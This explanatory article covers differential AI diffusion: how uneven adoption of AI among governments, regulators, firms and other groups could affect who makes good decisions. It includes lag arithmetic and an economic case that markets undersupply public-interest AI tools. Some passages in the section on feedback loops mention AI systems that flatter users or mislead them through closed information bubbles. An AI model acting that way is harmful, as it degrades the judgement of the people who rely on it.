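# Differential AI diffusion: how uneven adoption of AI affects which groups make good decisions

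## What differential AI diffusion means and where the idea came from

Differential AI diffusion is the spread of AI through a society at different speeds or depths among different groups or for different purposes. Most people who write about it worry that if AI helps its users weigh evidence, forecast events and negotiate, groups that adopt it late may make worse decisions than the groups they have to deal with. They worry that these late adopters may include governments, legislatures and regulators.

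Suppose a large company wants to buy a rival and must persuade a competition regulator that prices will not rise. It gives the job to AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf) running on a frontier model, one of the most capable general models of the day. Over a weekend, the agents read every decision the regulator has published, run several hundred versions of an economic model, keep the versions that favour the deal, and draft answers to the objections the regulator's staff usually raise. The staff have a statutory deadline and an older chatbot that their IT department cleared for summarising documents. They may still reach the right answer, but they have no time to rerun the models and find out which results the company left out, so they judge the case largely on evidence the company picked. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, an essay for the research organisation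 Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) similarly warns that without better tools for checking compliance, regulators may be unable to understand or supervise what AI companies and their systems do.

### Access, adoption and depth of use

The regulator could have fallen behind for several reasons, and separate terms help distinguish them. Access means being able to use an AI system of a given quality, whether or not one does. Adoption is one person's or organisation's decision to use AI in its work. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through a society over time. *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* (Culbreth, 2026) cites a plainer definition from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, the widespread adoption of new technologies. Writers on the rivalry between the United States and China often apply the term to whole countries. Differential diffusion also covers gaps inside a country,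 such as between a ministry and the firms it oversees. The adoption lag is how long one group trails another in using AI of the same quality.

Access to AI can improve without adoption increasing. In January 2025, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov, a version of its chatbot that US agencies can run in their own cloud environments. A few months later, Vaintrob cited it as a hopeful sign but still expected the government to lag behind. She pointed mainly to obstacles other than access: too few technical staff, convoluted procurement, old IT systems, and officials who take a risk by trying something new and gain little if it works.

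Depth of use is how far an organisation has built AI into its work. In shallow use, individual employees put occasional questions to a good AI assistant, while in deep use, as Vaintrob describes it, an institution automates whole processes or changes how it reaches decisions. A survey that asks only whether people use AI will count both as adopters. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks separately at firms, business functions within firms and workers' tasks. Employment tended to fall in firms that deployed AI in their business functions. Workers' use of AI for particular tasks was not associated with a fall in employment once the researchers had controlled for the deeper kinds of use.

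AI has also spread unevenly in schools. Campos and Singleton (2026) surveyed school principals across the United States for *AI Diffusion Gaps* and found that AI use had spread rapidly, but teacher training, guidance and school policies had lagged behind. Pupils used AI for homework and writing, and teachers used it for lesson planning and administration. Schools with a larger share of disadvantaged pupils had integrated AI less, a difference that could easily be missed by counting the schools with some AI use.

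### Who uses AI, and what they use it for

Adoption can also be uneven within a single government, both between agencies and between branches. By Vaintrob's figures, the US Department of Defense accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts, but historically for only a minority of federal spending on information technology. A year later, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) described faster and broader adoption, though much of the use was still in a handful of large agencies. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, executive branches are going to deploy frontier AI in military, intelligence and police work, while the legislatures that should check them often lack both access and capacity.

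There is also unevenness between uses. A society can apply AI heavily to one purpose and hardly at all to another, even if everyone has the same models. 80,000 Hours, in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (2025), expects companies to build forecasting systems for financial trading without any encouragement, and sees much less commercial pressure to build systems that forecast other things or help people reason about ethics. (80,000 Hours is a non-profit that advises people on careers.)

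Closing one of these gaps can leave the other open. All the parties to an arms treaty might have equally good models, but nobody may have built a system to check whether they comply. Or somebody might build an excellent forecasting system that only a few hedge funds can afford to run.

### Good decisions, and tools for making them

Good decisions, as the term is used here, rest on accurate beliefs, sound forecasts, workable agreements and timely action. Lukas Finnveden, in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024), wants the people or AI systems that make important decisions to hold informed, unbiased beliefs based on as much of the available evidence as is practical. But knowing the facts is often not enough. 80,000 Hours lists decades of inaction on climate science, weak responses to early warnings about COVID-19, and wars that all sides later regretted. In some of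 these cases people misread the situation, and in others they saw the problem but could not agree on what to do. Timely action matters more if AI speeds up everything else, because decisions that once took years may have to be made within months.

A decision can pass all four tests and still be bad for everybody else. A lobbyist who predicts a vote correctly and strikes a durable bargain in time has decided well by those tests. 80,000 Hours concedes that better understanding and coordination make people better at reaching their goals, and that some people's goals are harmful. But it guesses that truly malicious actors are uncommon and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or failed cooperation. Its argument depends heavily on that guess. If the guess is wrong about even a few powerful groups, it matters a great deal who else has the tools.

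The tools fall into two families. Epistemic tools help people find out what is true or what is likely to happen. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes one example, "ambient superforecasting", named after superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. A user types a loose question, such as how good British AI will be in two years. The system turns it into several questions with checkable answers, looks up comparable past cases to get a starting estimate, searches for newer information, and gives each answer a probability. It then explains the result in ordinary language, including how the precise questions might differ from what the user meant. Forethought judged in February 2026 that a basic version was already within reach, since current systems forecast about as well as strong human performers. It expected more difficulty with unprecedented events, where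 past cases help least.

Coordination tools help groups negotiate, verify and keep agreements. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) includes automated negotiation, in which AI systems bargain for each party through a neutral system that all parties trust with confidential information. Suppose a company would accept monthly inspections if its designs stay secret, and a regulator would stop asking for the designs if it could inspect monthly. Each side hides its fallback because it fears that revealing it will weaken its position. A neutral system that knows both fallbacks can propose the deal without telling either side what the other would have settled for. This works only if both parties use the system, whereas a private negotiating assistant may help only the side that owns it.

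### From what gets built to who uses it

The idea comes from an older one about the order in which technologies are developed. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that anyone could stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and noted that for some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. He thought people have more influence over how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps over their order. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before new biological weapons, and defences against self-replicating nanomachines should come before many independent powers can build the machines.

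Bostrom's account only briefly considers who uses a technology. He counted an advance that helps attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless a country "we identify as responsible" makes it. He also thought early superintelligence was desirable, despite its dangers, partly because it could advise on policy, but he did not ask whom it would advise first.

In the working paper *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues later turned the proposal into a principle for research funders and regulators. The principle still focused on the order in which technologies appear, and aimed to influence it so that some technologies can reduce the risks of others. They cited low-emission energy as a precedent and thought synthetic biology and AI were promising areas to apply it next.

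Finnveden's 2024 essay is mostly in this tradition too. He wanted AI to become good at understanding and predicting the world relative to its ability to build new technologies, and most of his projects aim at that. But one short paragraph is about when different groups get access to AI. He wrote that even if nobody changes how fast AI's powers of judgement develop, whether important decisions benefit from them may depend on how quickly different actors get them. If the powers are strong enough, it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get them at a similar time, so that each can check the others. Including opposition parties matters because a government that forecasts and plans far better than its opposition has an advantage it didn't win in an election.

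In March 2025, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for speeding up epistemic and coordination tools in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security*. In its appendices they called this "differential application development", meaning speeding up chosen uses of AI while leaving the underlying technology alone. They mostly proposed methods for developers, such as better training data and more computing power, but added that the obstacle is sometimes a poor interface, a lack of trust, or an institution that is not ready. Vaintrob's essay on the US government followed within weeks and was entirely about adoption. She argued that different groups were integrating the same general technology at different rates, so some would get more help from it than others, even without special tools. She expected this gap to widen, partly because early gains compound.

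80,000 Hours combined the two concerns that September. It argued that the most powerful actors will by default have better technology than everyone else, so people who build decision tools should also make them widely accessible and equip key institutions to use them. In December 2025, Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?*, by Cotton-Barratt, Vaintrob and Oliver Sourbut, listed speeding or slowing adoption among the ways to influence which AI-driven changes come first. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that an authoritarian-leaning government with first access to superior strategic insight could use it to entrench itself, perhaps without the public ever learning that the technology existed. Vaintrob agreed that the outcome depends on "differential access/adoption" as well as on how applications are designed. In its 2026 sketches, Forethought accordingly warned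 that forecasting tools are most likely to do good if many people have them. If performance keeps improving with the computing power used on each question, those who can afford the best forecasts could use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

Forethought published most of these pieces, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges drawing extensively on Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's article, so the agreement among them is not independent confirmation. They disagree about how much effort the matter deserves. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggested that around 30 per cent of people working on existential risk should already focus on helpful AI applications, which they take to include automated safety research. 80,000 Hours would start with a few hundred people working on decision tools and see how the field develops.

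### The argument in five links

None of these authors sets out the reasoning as a single chain, but their claims fit together into one:

1. Adoption of AI is uneven. Surveys and usage records can show this for people and firms. For public bodies there are also official inventories, job advertisements and interviews with staff. The difficulty is to measure depth of use as well as the number of users.
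2. AI improves decisions. This needs controlled experiments in which chance determines who gets the AI, since people who choose to use it may already be better at the work. The experiments also have to measure the quality of judgements, forecasts or agreements. Hours saved are a different thing.
3. So early adopters decide better than others. Negotiation experiments in which one side has the stronger AI test this most directly. Case reports can add what happened when some organisations had a powerful model and others had to manage without it.
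4. Markets will not correct this in time. The support here is mostly economic theory, along with evidence on how fast prices fall and laggards catch up. The words "in time" matter, because Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt themselves expect markets to supply most valuable applications eventually and hope to gain months or perhaps years.
5. Deliberate action can. Only attempts to change who adopts AI can show this, through training, easier procurement or subsidised access, for example. They have to count the harm as well, since Vaintrob warns that hasty adoption could make a government dependent on its suppliers or lead it to deploy unsafe systems.

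The third claim follows less securely than the word "so" suggests, because it assumes that AI helps late adopters about as much as early ones, or at least not so much more that they catch up as soon as they start. Consistent with this, *Who Adopts Matters* (2026) reports that workers in different skill groups who use generative AI save almost the same share of their hours (4.5 and 4.3 per cent), so the gap between the groups comes entirely from how many of them use it. If decisions followed the same pattern, spreading adoption would close most of the gap in decision-making. But they may not. In *Who Uses AI (and How)?* (2026), Alex Imas describes a trial in which Kenyan entrepreneurs got the same AI adviser, and the stronger businesses earned more while the weaker ones did worse.

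## How a delay in adoption can become a gap in decision-making: theoretical arguments

Vaintrob expects the US government to fall further behind private companies as AI improves. She argues that old obstacles to adopting new technology will persist, that companies can use early gains to make further gains, and that the same delay will put the government at a greater disadvantage if AI progress accelerates.

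Most of the obstacles Vaintrob lists, such as slow procurement and a shortage of technical staff, also slowed agencies' adoption of earlier technologies, and better models do little to remove them. AI adds some new obstacles. A model is most useful to an agency if it can search the agency's records, but many of those records are on paper, sit in incompatible systems or contain information that few people are allowed to see. Vaintrob thinks agencies may sort out their data over time, but she warns that AI agents could be especially hard to deploy in government, so an agency might learn to use one kind of tool just as companies move on to the next. Companies, meanwhile, risk losing customers if they fail to adapt, and those with early access to the best models start with an advantage.

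A company that uses AI well earns profits and learns which tasks to hand over to it, and both make further adoption easier. A government agency has no profits to reinvest, but Vaintrob points out that it could use the staff time it saves early on to manage later AI systems.

Compounding doesn't always widen a lead, though. Suppose an organisation gets 20 per cent better at using AI with every year of practice. A company that starts 18 months before its regulator will be about 31 per cent better when the regulator starts. If both keep improving at that rate, the company will still be 31 per cent better a decade later. Its proportional lead grows only if being ahead helps it learn faster. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) describes one way this could happen, in which a dominant firm uses its private data to build better agents, which attract more users, who generate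 more data.

Vaintrob acknowledges that the gap may not widen. The government could make AI adoption a top national priority or take more direct control of AI development, or progress could stall long enough for laggards to catch up.

### The arithmetic of a lag

Take any measure of capability on which doubling makes sense, such as the length of the tasks an AI system can finish. Suppose the best AI doubles on that measure every D months, and one group uses whatever was best L months ago. That group has missed L/D doublings, so as a share of the leader's capability it has

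1 / 2^(L/D)

If capability doubles every six months, a group 18 months behind has missed three doublings, so the leader has 8 times its capability. If capability doubles every three months, the same group has missed six doublings, and the leader has 64 times its capability. The table gives the leader's advantage for other lags.

| Adoption lag | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 3 months |
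|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 18 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 24 months | 4 times | 16 times | 256 times |

When the capabilities of a leader and a laggard double at the same steady rate, the ratio between them stays the same while the absolute gap grows. For example, if the leader scores 8 and the laggard 1, the difference is 7. With a doubling time of six months, they score 16 and 2 after six months, a difference of 14, and 32 and 4 after a year, a difference of 28. The leader's score is still eight times the laggard's, and the laggard has become four times as capable as it was a year earlier.

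Vaintrob writes that if AI progresses faster than linearly, a fixed lag will turn into a growing capability gap. The absolute gap does grow, but the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's can shrink. If capability grew with the square of time, for example, a group 18 months behind would have a quarter of the leader's capability in month 36 and a little over half in month 72, although the absolute gap would have more than doubled.

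If AI capability has been doubling at a steady rate, the ratio between the leader's capability and the laggard's grows only if progress speeds up or the lag lengthens. If the doubling time falls from six months to three, a group that is 18 months behind gradually goes from an eighth of the leader's capability to a sixty-fourth, because the ratio depends on the number of doublings in the past 18 months. Nine months after the change, that number is 4.5, and the leader is about 23 times as capable. After 18 months it is 6, and the leader is 64 times as capable. To stay at an eighth, the laggard would have to cut its lag to nine months. An agency that still takes 18 months to buy software, as it always has, would therefore fall further behind.

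A 64-fold difference in capability doesn't necessarily make decisions 64 times as good, or even noticeably better. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn against inferring real-world usefulness from test scores. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the bar exam, but they think this is very weak evidence of how well it could practise law. The exam mostly tests knowledge that a model can retrieve, while preparing a legal filing requires judgement about strategy, on which reasonable lawyers disagree.

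They also doubt that extra capability helps much with forecasting. In a guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they stood by their prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. They think such teams, using fairly simple software, can already achieve nearly all the accuracy possible. If they are right, a ministry with good forecasters and an old model could forecast almost as well as a company with a much stronger model.

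In other work, a small difference in capability may matter a great deal. If an audit has a hundred steps and any error spoils the result, a system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete the audit correctly about 37 times in 100. A system that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time will succeed about 90 times in 100. The two systems would look almost equally good on a test of single steps, but a regulator could hand the whole audit only to the better one.

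### Shared problems and contests

How much a lag matters also depends on whether a group is competing against others or working on a shared problem. In a pandemic, a health agency's success at detecting the outbreak, predicting its spread and distributing vaccines depends mainly on its own ability and on the virus. If a drug company has AI eight times as capable, the agency is no worse off, and it may benefit because the company finds a treatment sooner. Even an agency that always stays 18 months behind can handle each outbreak better than the last, as long as its own tools keep improving.

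A regulator's success in reviewing a merger depends on how its staff's ability compares with the company's. If both sides' tools become four times as good, the staff may catch no more misleading evidence than before. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor think strong competition in legal services and scientific research turns AI's productivity gains into arms races that add little of value to society.

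Economists often model a contest by giving each side a chance of winning that depends on relative strength. If the regulator has strength R and the company has strength F, the regulator wins with probability

R^k / (R^k + F^k)

where k expresses how much strength counts. With k = 1 and an eighth of the company's strength, the regulator wins one case in nine. With k = 0.1, which might describe cases that the law and the facts almost settle by themselves, it wins about 45 in 100. If the company's advantage grows from 8 to 64, the regulator's chance falls to one in 65 in the first setting but only to about 40 in 100 in the second. So even a huge lead in capability might hardly matter, or might decide nearly everything. Theory alone can't supply the value of k. That takes experiments between unequal opponents.

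Many real problems are only partly contests between opponents. A pandemic, for example, becomes partly a contest if somebody has used AI to design the pathogen. Even without an opponent, an agency that adopts AI late may struggle if its problems get harder. Vaintrob expects AI to make events faster and harder to understand, and to add to the government's administrative burden. Some contests also have no obvious moment of defeat. Vaintrob describes how power could shift inside a government without deliberate subversion, because offices with AI can handle more work and start taking on more responsibility.

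### Who can check whom

The regulator's problem is also why Finnveden wants AI companies, governments and opposition parties to gain strong epistemic tools at a similar time. Suppose a government announces that its forecasts show a crisis coming and asks parliament for emergency powers. An opposition party with equally good tools can make its own forecast and see whether the danger looks as great. Without such tools, it must trust the government's forecast or reject it without knowing whether it is right. Similarly, a government with such tools can check an AI company's prediction that a new model will be safe, and the opposition can object if the government accepts that prediction too easily. A year's delay in getting the tools may be too long, since by then the government may have the emergency powers and the company may have released the model.

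Finnveden left open whether the tools would spread this way. In his Forethought essay, he could imagine leading AI projects working continuously on forecasting and strategic analysis and sharing the results with other key institutions, but he could as easily imagine them using their AI almost exclusively for other work, such as technical research. He expected AI companies and governments to have a big advantage in developing epistemic tools when transformative AI first arrives, because they would have access to frontier models. An opposition party has no such advantage, so it is the most likely of the three to lack these tools.

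Even with equal tools, the parties may distrust each other's results. Finnveden suggests that groups with different politics could jointly verify a central system, or could each train a truth-seeking AI and see whether the answers converge. He thinks people may support such methods more readily while they still expect the results to favour their own beliefs. This is a reason to start early, before anyone knows whose beliefs the results will contradict. However, his proposal would still leave the parties with unequal access to data. A government can give its model intelligence reports and tax records that an opposition party cannot see, so the party may be unable to reproduce the government's forecast even with the same model.

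Sharp and colleagues list more ways in which parties with nominally equal access can be unequal. They consider the availability, quality and quantity of AI agents:

- **Availability** is whether a person or organisation can use an agent at all. Access to a good model isn't enough, because turning it into a working agent takes additional software and expertise. Some groups also refuse to use agents for ethical or practical reasons.
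- **Quality** covers an agent's intelligence, speed and reliability, the databases and software it can reach, and its disposition. An aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation and badly in customer service.
- **Quantity** is how many agents a party can run together. A large group can split up a problem or try many approaches in parallel, which a single agent would be too slow to do.

The lag arithmetic mostly measures differences in quality, and only those that come from using an older model. A regulator with today's best model has no lag by that measure. But if it can afford only ten agents to read a merger file while the company pays for ten thousand to prepare it, the company can still produce evidence faster than the regulator can check it. Sharp and colleagues expect companies to sell basic agents cheaply to almost everyone and charge more for agents that reason better and can use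 more software. They warn that individuals and small organisations could be unable to afford large groups of agents. A rich group could use many agents to overwhelm a public consultation.

They also expect the advantages to compound, since many good agents working together can do far more than one weak one. Even if everyone had the same number of identical agents, some people would be better at using them.

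### When good and bad judgement reinforce themselves

These arguments mostly treat AI as an advantage for whoever has it. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* (2026) considers how AI could also make its users' judgement worse, and why small early differences might grow. People who reason well and have good information can more easily recognise which tools will help them reason better, while people with poor information have more trouble noticing what is wrong with it. Forethought cites the Scientific Revolution as a case where good habits of inquiry reinforced themselves and, at the other extreme, mentions cults that make members cut off friends who question the group.

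AI adds feedback loops of its own. Developers train new models partly on text that earlier models wrote, so errors in that text may reappear in the new models. Early systems also shape what users expect, and therefore which AI products companies can sell. If people get used to a chatbot that always sounds certain, a more honest competitor may seem worse.

Some forces counteract these loops. Keeping a whole population misinformed takes effort and willing accomplices, and the lies may provoke opposition. People and institutions also learn to spot new forms of deception. Forethought thinks AI will weaken both forces, since automated labour can replace the accomplices and AI may change the flow of information faster than people adapt. It considers it fairly likely that society's understanding will become much better or much worse than it has ever been. But this forecast rests on historical examples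 and plausible mechanisms. Nobody has measured how strong the loops are, and comparing them with the correcting forces is mostly guesswork.

If the feedback loops are strong, which tool a group adopts could matter more than when it adopts it. Two ministries might adopt AI in the same month, yet the quality of their decisions could diverge for years because one chose a system that flatters its users. An early adopter may also trust an imperfect system so much that it doesn't switch when a better one appears, so a late adopter that starts with the better system would make better decisions. But a group that refuses to adopt AI can still be misled by it. In one of Forethought's sketches, people retreat into closed information bubbles run by AI while their employers hold back from using similar systems, and the institutions still end up with a distorted picture because their employees bring their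 distorted views to work.

Forethought leaves open whether good outcomes require improving everyone's understanding or improving the clearest thinking. The answer would affect which inequalities are harmful. Letting a few officials and company leaders get the best tools first might be acceptable if outcomes depended on their judging correctly, but it would be dangerous if outcomes depended on voters noticing when those same people were lying.

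Forethought is also unsure whether a privileged group could keep its own judgement sound while everyone else's got worse. Companies and nations with a lot of computing power might find it easy to mislead those who try to hold them to account. Their own AI systems might then learn from the same misleading public information and eventually damage their judgement too. Or they might keep good information for themselves and leave everyone else confused indefinitely.

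### The reply that organisations change slowly

The large factors in the lag table apply only if leaders put new AI to work about as fast as it appears. Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations change much too slowly for that. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay separates the invention of AI methods, the building of products, adoption and diffusion, each with its own speed limit. They expect the large economic and social effects to take decades.

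Their main precedent is electricity, which did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners saw no substantial gain from electrifying until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently. Narayanan and Kapoor found early signs of the same slowness in AI. They cite a study from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours.

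Their argument implies that a regulator may trail the firms it oversees by much less than it trails the frontier. Suppose a regulator is 18 months behind the frontier, but the firm it oversees is 12 months behind because it also has to retrain staff and reorganise its work. The regulator then trails the firm by only six months. If capability doubles every six months, the firm has twice the regulator's capability, whereas a firm at the frontier would have eight times the regulator's capability. And if the largest effects take decades to arrive, the regulator has time to hire people and correct its mistakes.

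Fast technical progress doesn't refute this view by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their guide that they expect slow effects even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly. A better test is how fast people put AI to use and how much they can hand over to it. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* recalled an interview in which Narayanan gave one such test, saying he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

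Some later evidence counts against Kapoor and Narayanan's view. In May 2026, they and three colleagues used their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, to examine Google's announcement that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $900 (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). They criticised Google for withholding the prompt, code and logs, but accepted that the experiment added to mounting evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. This doesn't quite meet Narayanan's test, but it removes one of the practical limits on how much work an organisation can delegate.

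In June, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, called adoption in software engineering "exceptionally rapid", so at least one large profession has not waited decades to take up AI. They said this fast adoption had still not caused the mass layoffs that many people predicted. They divide knowledge work into deciding what to do, executing it and delivering the result, and argue that AI compresses only the execution. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) summarises the essay as saying that people must still specify what to build, verify and answer for what they deliver, and understand the business well enough to do both.

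This distinction matters more than the layoffs for the question of who decides well. If AI mainly speeds up execution, leaders may gain little in judgement. But contests between organisations involve a lot of execution. The merger regulator's staff may judge as wisely as the company's lawyers and still lose because they can check only a tenth of the evidence in time.

Another difficulty with the reply is that adoption can be slow on average and still very uneven. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to arrive at different times in different sectors, and they find adoption slowest where mistakes do serious harm. When they reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Caution is often justified. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests,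 then missed two thirds of cases in practice. But public bodies do much of this high-stakes work, while a company preparing a lobbying campaign faces few comparable limits. The caution that keeps leads small within medicine could therefore let firms get further ahead of the regulators that oversee them.

The reply is weakest when the leading firm is an AI company. AI companies write software, the kind of work where AI adoption has been fastest, and they can use their models before they go on sale. Technical expertise in advanced AI also remains concentrated in a handful of companies, and the government is trying to catch up, according to a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025).

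In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for attackers, who they say can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. They think AI-assisted cyberattacks are a real risk to schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. They are somewhat reassured by the history of automated tools for finding software flaws, because defenders could use these tools as freely as attackers and had better access to their own systems. But the tools helped because defenders used them, and a small hospital may have nobody able to use them.

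Whether slow diffusion helps public bodies adapt also depends on whether they use the extra time. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide mentions air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of keeping it. In their May 2026 essay, they attribute the US government's weak capacity to act to veto points and procedures that have accumulated over decades. They largely agree with Vaintrob on this, though they are much less worried about the speed of AI. Federal adoption has become faster and broader since she wrote, as Brookings reported in 2026, but her argument is about the gap between government and companies, and companies have been adopting more AI too.

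Other critics reject more of the normal-technology view. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will be slow to diffuse once it exists. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Even if AI is not continuous with them, Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about how long it takes to reorganise a ministry.

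### Whether cheap tools let laggards catch up

A more hopeful reply is that AI is unusually easy to adopt late. A government that wanted electricity had to build power stations and wires, but an agency that is 18 months behind can in principle eliminate its lag in access tomorrow by subscribing to the newest model, without buying the versions it missed. Sharp and colleagues expect falling costs to help, and suggest that extra capability may bring diminishing benefits for many tasks. Cheap, "good enough" agents could then spread widely even while the best ones stayed ahead. People can also instruct AI in ordinary language, which may be one reason ChatGPT's website was among the most visited in India and Nigeria in 2025.

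Simple design changes can also speed up use. Nearly a year after OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's guide. When GPT-5 began choosing automatically between quick and slower answers, use of the reasoning models rose dramatically. Most of those users had already had access but had lagged behind the leaders in use, and they caught up without learning anything new.

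Specialised tools may also become easier to build. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that as AI automates research and development, anyone willing to spend enough on computing will be able to build strong epistemic tools quickly. A ministry that had neglected forecasting for years might then commission a good system and have it soon. It would still need money for computing and officials who consult the forecasts before they decide. Vaintrob's obstacles mostly affect this use of forecasts, and a lower price doesn't remove them. An agency hurrying to catch up may also skip testing.

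Cheap AI tools help groups most when they work on shared problems. A health agency with a good enough forecasting system can prepare for an epidemic even if a hedge fund has a better one. Cheap tools help less when groups compete, because opponents can buy them too, and a company with a fixed budget can run twice as many agents when the price halves.

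## Why markets may undersupply socially important uses of AI: economic arguments

Falling prices help a late adopter only if somebody has built the tool it needs. A health agency can subscribe to a frontier model, but not to an outbreak-forecasting system that no company thought worth building. Economists have a standard explanation for why useful products sometimes don't get built, and it applies to some uses of AI much better than to others.

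### Private and social return

The private return on a product is what its builder or buyer gains, and the social return is what everyone gains, including them. The two differ when a product has externalities, which are effects on people who neither sell it nor pay for it. *Externalities* (Helbling, 2017), an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, uses pollution as the example of a harmful one. A factory will produce too much if it doesn't pay the medical bills of neighbours made ill by its pollution. Research has a beneficial externality because other companies can use the resulting knowledge for free, so the company that pays for it will do less research than would be best for society.

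Some products benefit so many outsiders that economists call them public goods. An early warning of an epidemic is close to being one. Once a health agency publishes the warning, it can't stop anyone from acting on it (the warning is nonexcludable), and one hospital's use of it doesn't leave less for others (it is nonrival). Each hospital would like to have the warning but would prefer that someone else pay for it. Helbling notes that a public good may go unsupplied if its private benefits are small compared with its social benefits and its private costs are large.

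Private arrangements sometimes solve the problem. A patent lets a drug company charge for its discovery, and the economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the people affected by an externality could bargain over it. But such bargaining works only if property rights are clear, bargaining costs are low, and neither side hides important facts from the other. If an earlier epidemic warning were worth ten dollars to each of ten million people, for example, it would be impractical to organize them all to negotiate with a software company.

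Innovators usually keep only a small share of the gains from their innovations. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that in American business after the Second World War they captured about 2.2 per cent of the total, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004). He estimated that they captured 7 per cent in the first year, and that their profits then eroded by about a fifth annually as patents expired and competitors copied or overtook them. The 2.2 per cent figure is an average over very different industries. Drug companies may keep a large share because they sell well-defined products with strong patents, while in weather forecasting the knowledge is public and customers get nearly all the benefit.

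### A worthwhile tool that nobody builds

A simple model shows how a small share can stop a good project. A tool is worth V to society, costs c to build, and lets its builder capture a share a of its value. Society gains from the tool if V exceeds c, but a company that wants a profit builds it only if

aV > c

Suppose the outbreak-forecasting system would be worth $100 million to society and would cost $10 million to build. If the builder captures 5 per cent of the value, it earns $5 million, which is $5 million less than it spent. So nobody builds the system, even though it would leave society $90 million better off.

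A builder who captures 5 per cent of a tool's value profits only if the tool is worth more than 20 times its cost. At Nordhaus's average of 2.2 per cent, the tool must be worth more than 45 times its cost. Many inventions are worth that much, so an economy can still produce a lot of innovation even though innovators keep little of the value they create. But the model predicts that markets will undersupply tools that are worth many times their cost yet fall short of these multiples.

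AI is making software cheaper to build, so the loss may not last. If the cost halves every h months, it falls to c / 2^(t/h) after t months, and the company breaks even when that equals aV. The market therefore builds the tool late by

h × log2(c / aV)

months. In the example, c / aV is 2, so the delay is one halving. That means six months if costs halve every six months, or a year if they halve every year. The table keeps the same tool and varies the share that its builder captures.

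| Share captured | Halvings needed | Delay if costs halve every 6 months | Delay if costs halve every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | none | none |
| 5% | 1 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 2.2% | 2.2 | 13 months | 26 months |
| 1% | 3.3 | 20 months | 40 months |
| 0.1% | 6.6 | 40 months | 80 months |

Even a builder who captures almost none of a tool's value may find it worth building within a few years if costs keep falling fast. But much of the cost of some tools comes from interviews, inspections or clinical data, which AI may not make much cheaper. For those tools, the delay h could be many years.

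The formula also assumes that a, the builder's share, stays constant, but AI may make tools easier to copy as well as easier to build. If the share shrank by a quarter every time costs halved, the delay in the original example would grow from one halving to 1.7. If the share halved along with the cost, no company would ever build the tool for profit. The internet boom provides some evidence of low shares, since imitators quickly followed anyone with a bright idea. But once a tool costs only a few thousand dollars, a university department or a volunteer can build it without needing a profit.

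### Will the tools arrive anyway?

Companies are already racing to build models that reason well, and they have a growing incentive to turn them into specialised products. 80,000 Hours thinks there is some truth in an objection to its own advice, which is that good decision tools may therefore arrive by default and people who want to do good should work on something else. Forethought also expects markets to supply most valuable applications eventually. It thinks outsiders might speed up the most obviously lucrative ones by only weeks or a few months, but might speed up those that pay badly or are hard to envision by many months or even years.

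How much those months matter depends on when people need the tool. If the benefits of the outbreak system would come evenly over the next five years, a six-month wait costs society $10 million in benefits and saves $5 million in building costs, for a net loss of $5 million. A tool with the same value and cost might instead check compliance with a treaty that governments will either sign or abandon in three months. If that tool arrives in six months, society loses the whole $90 million.

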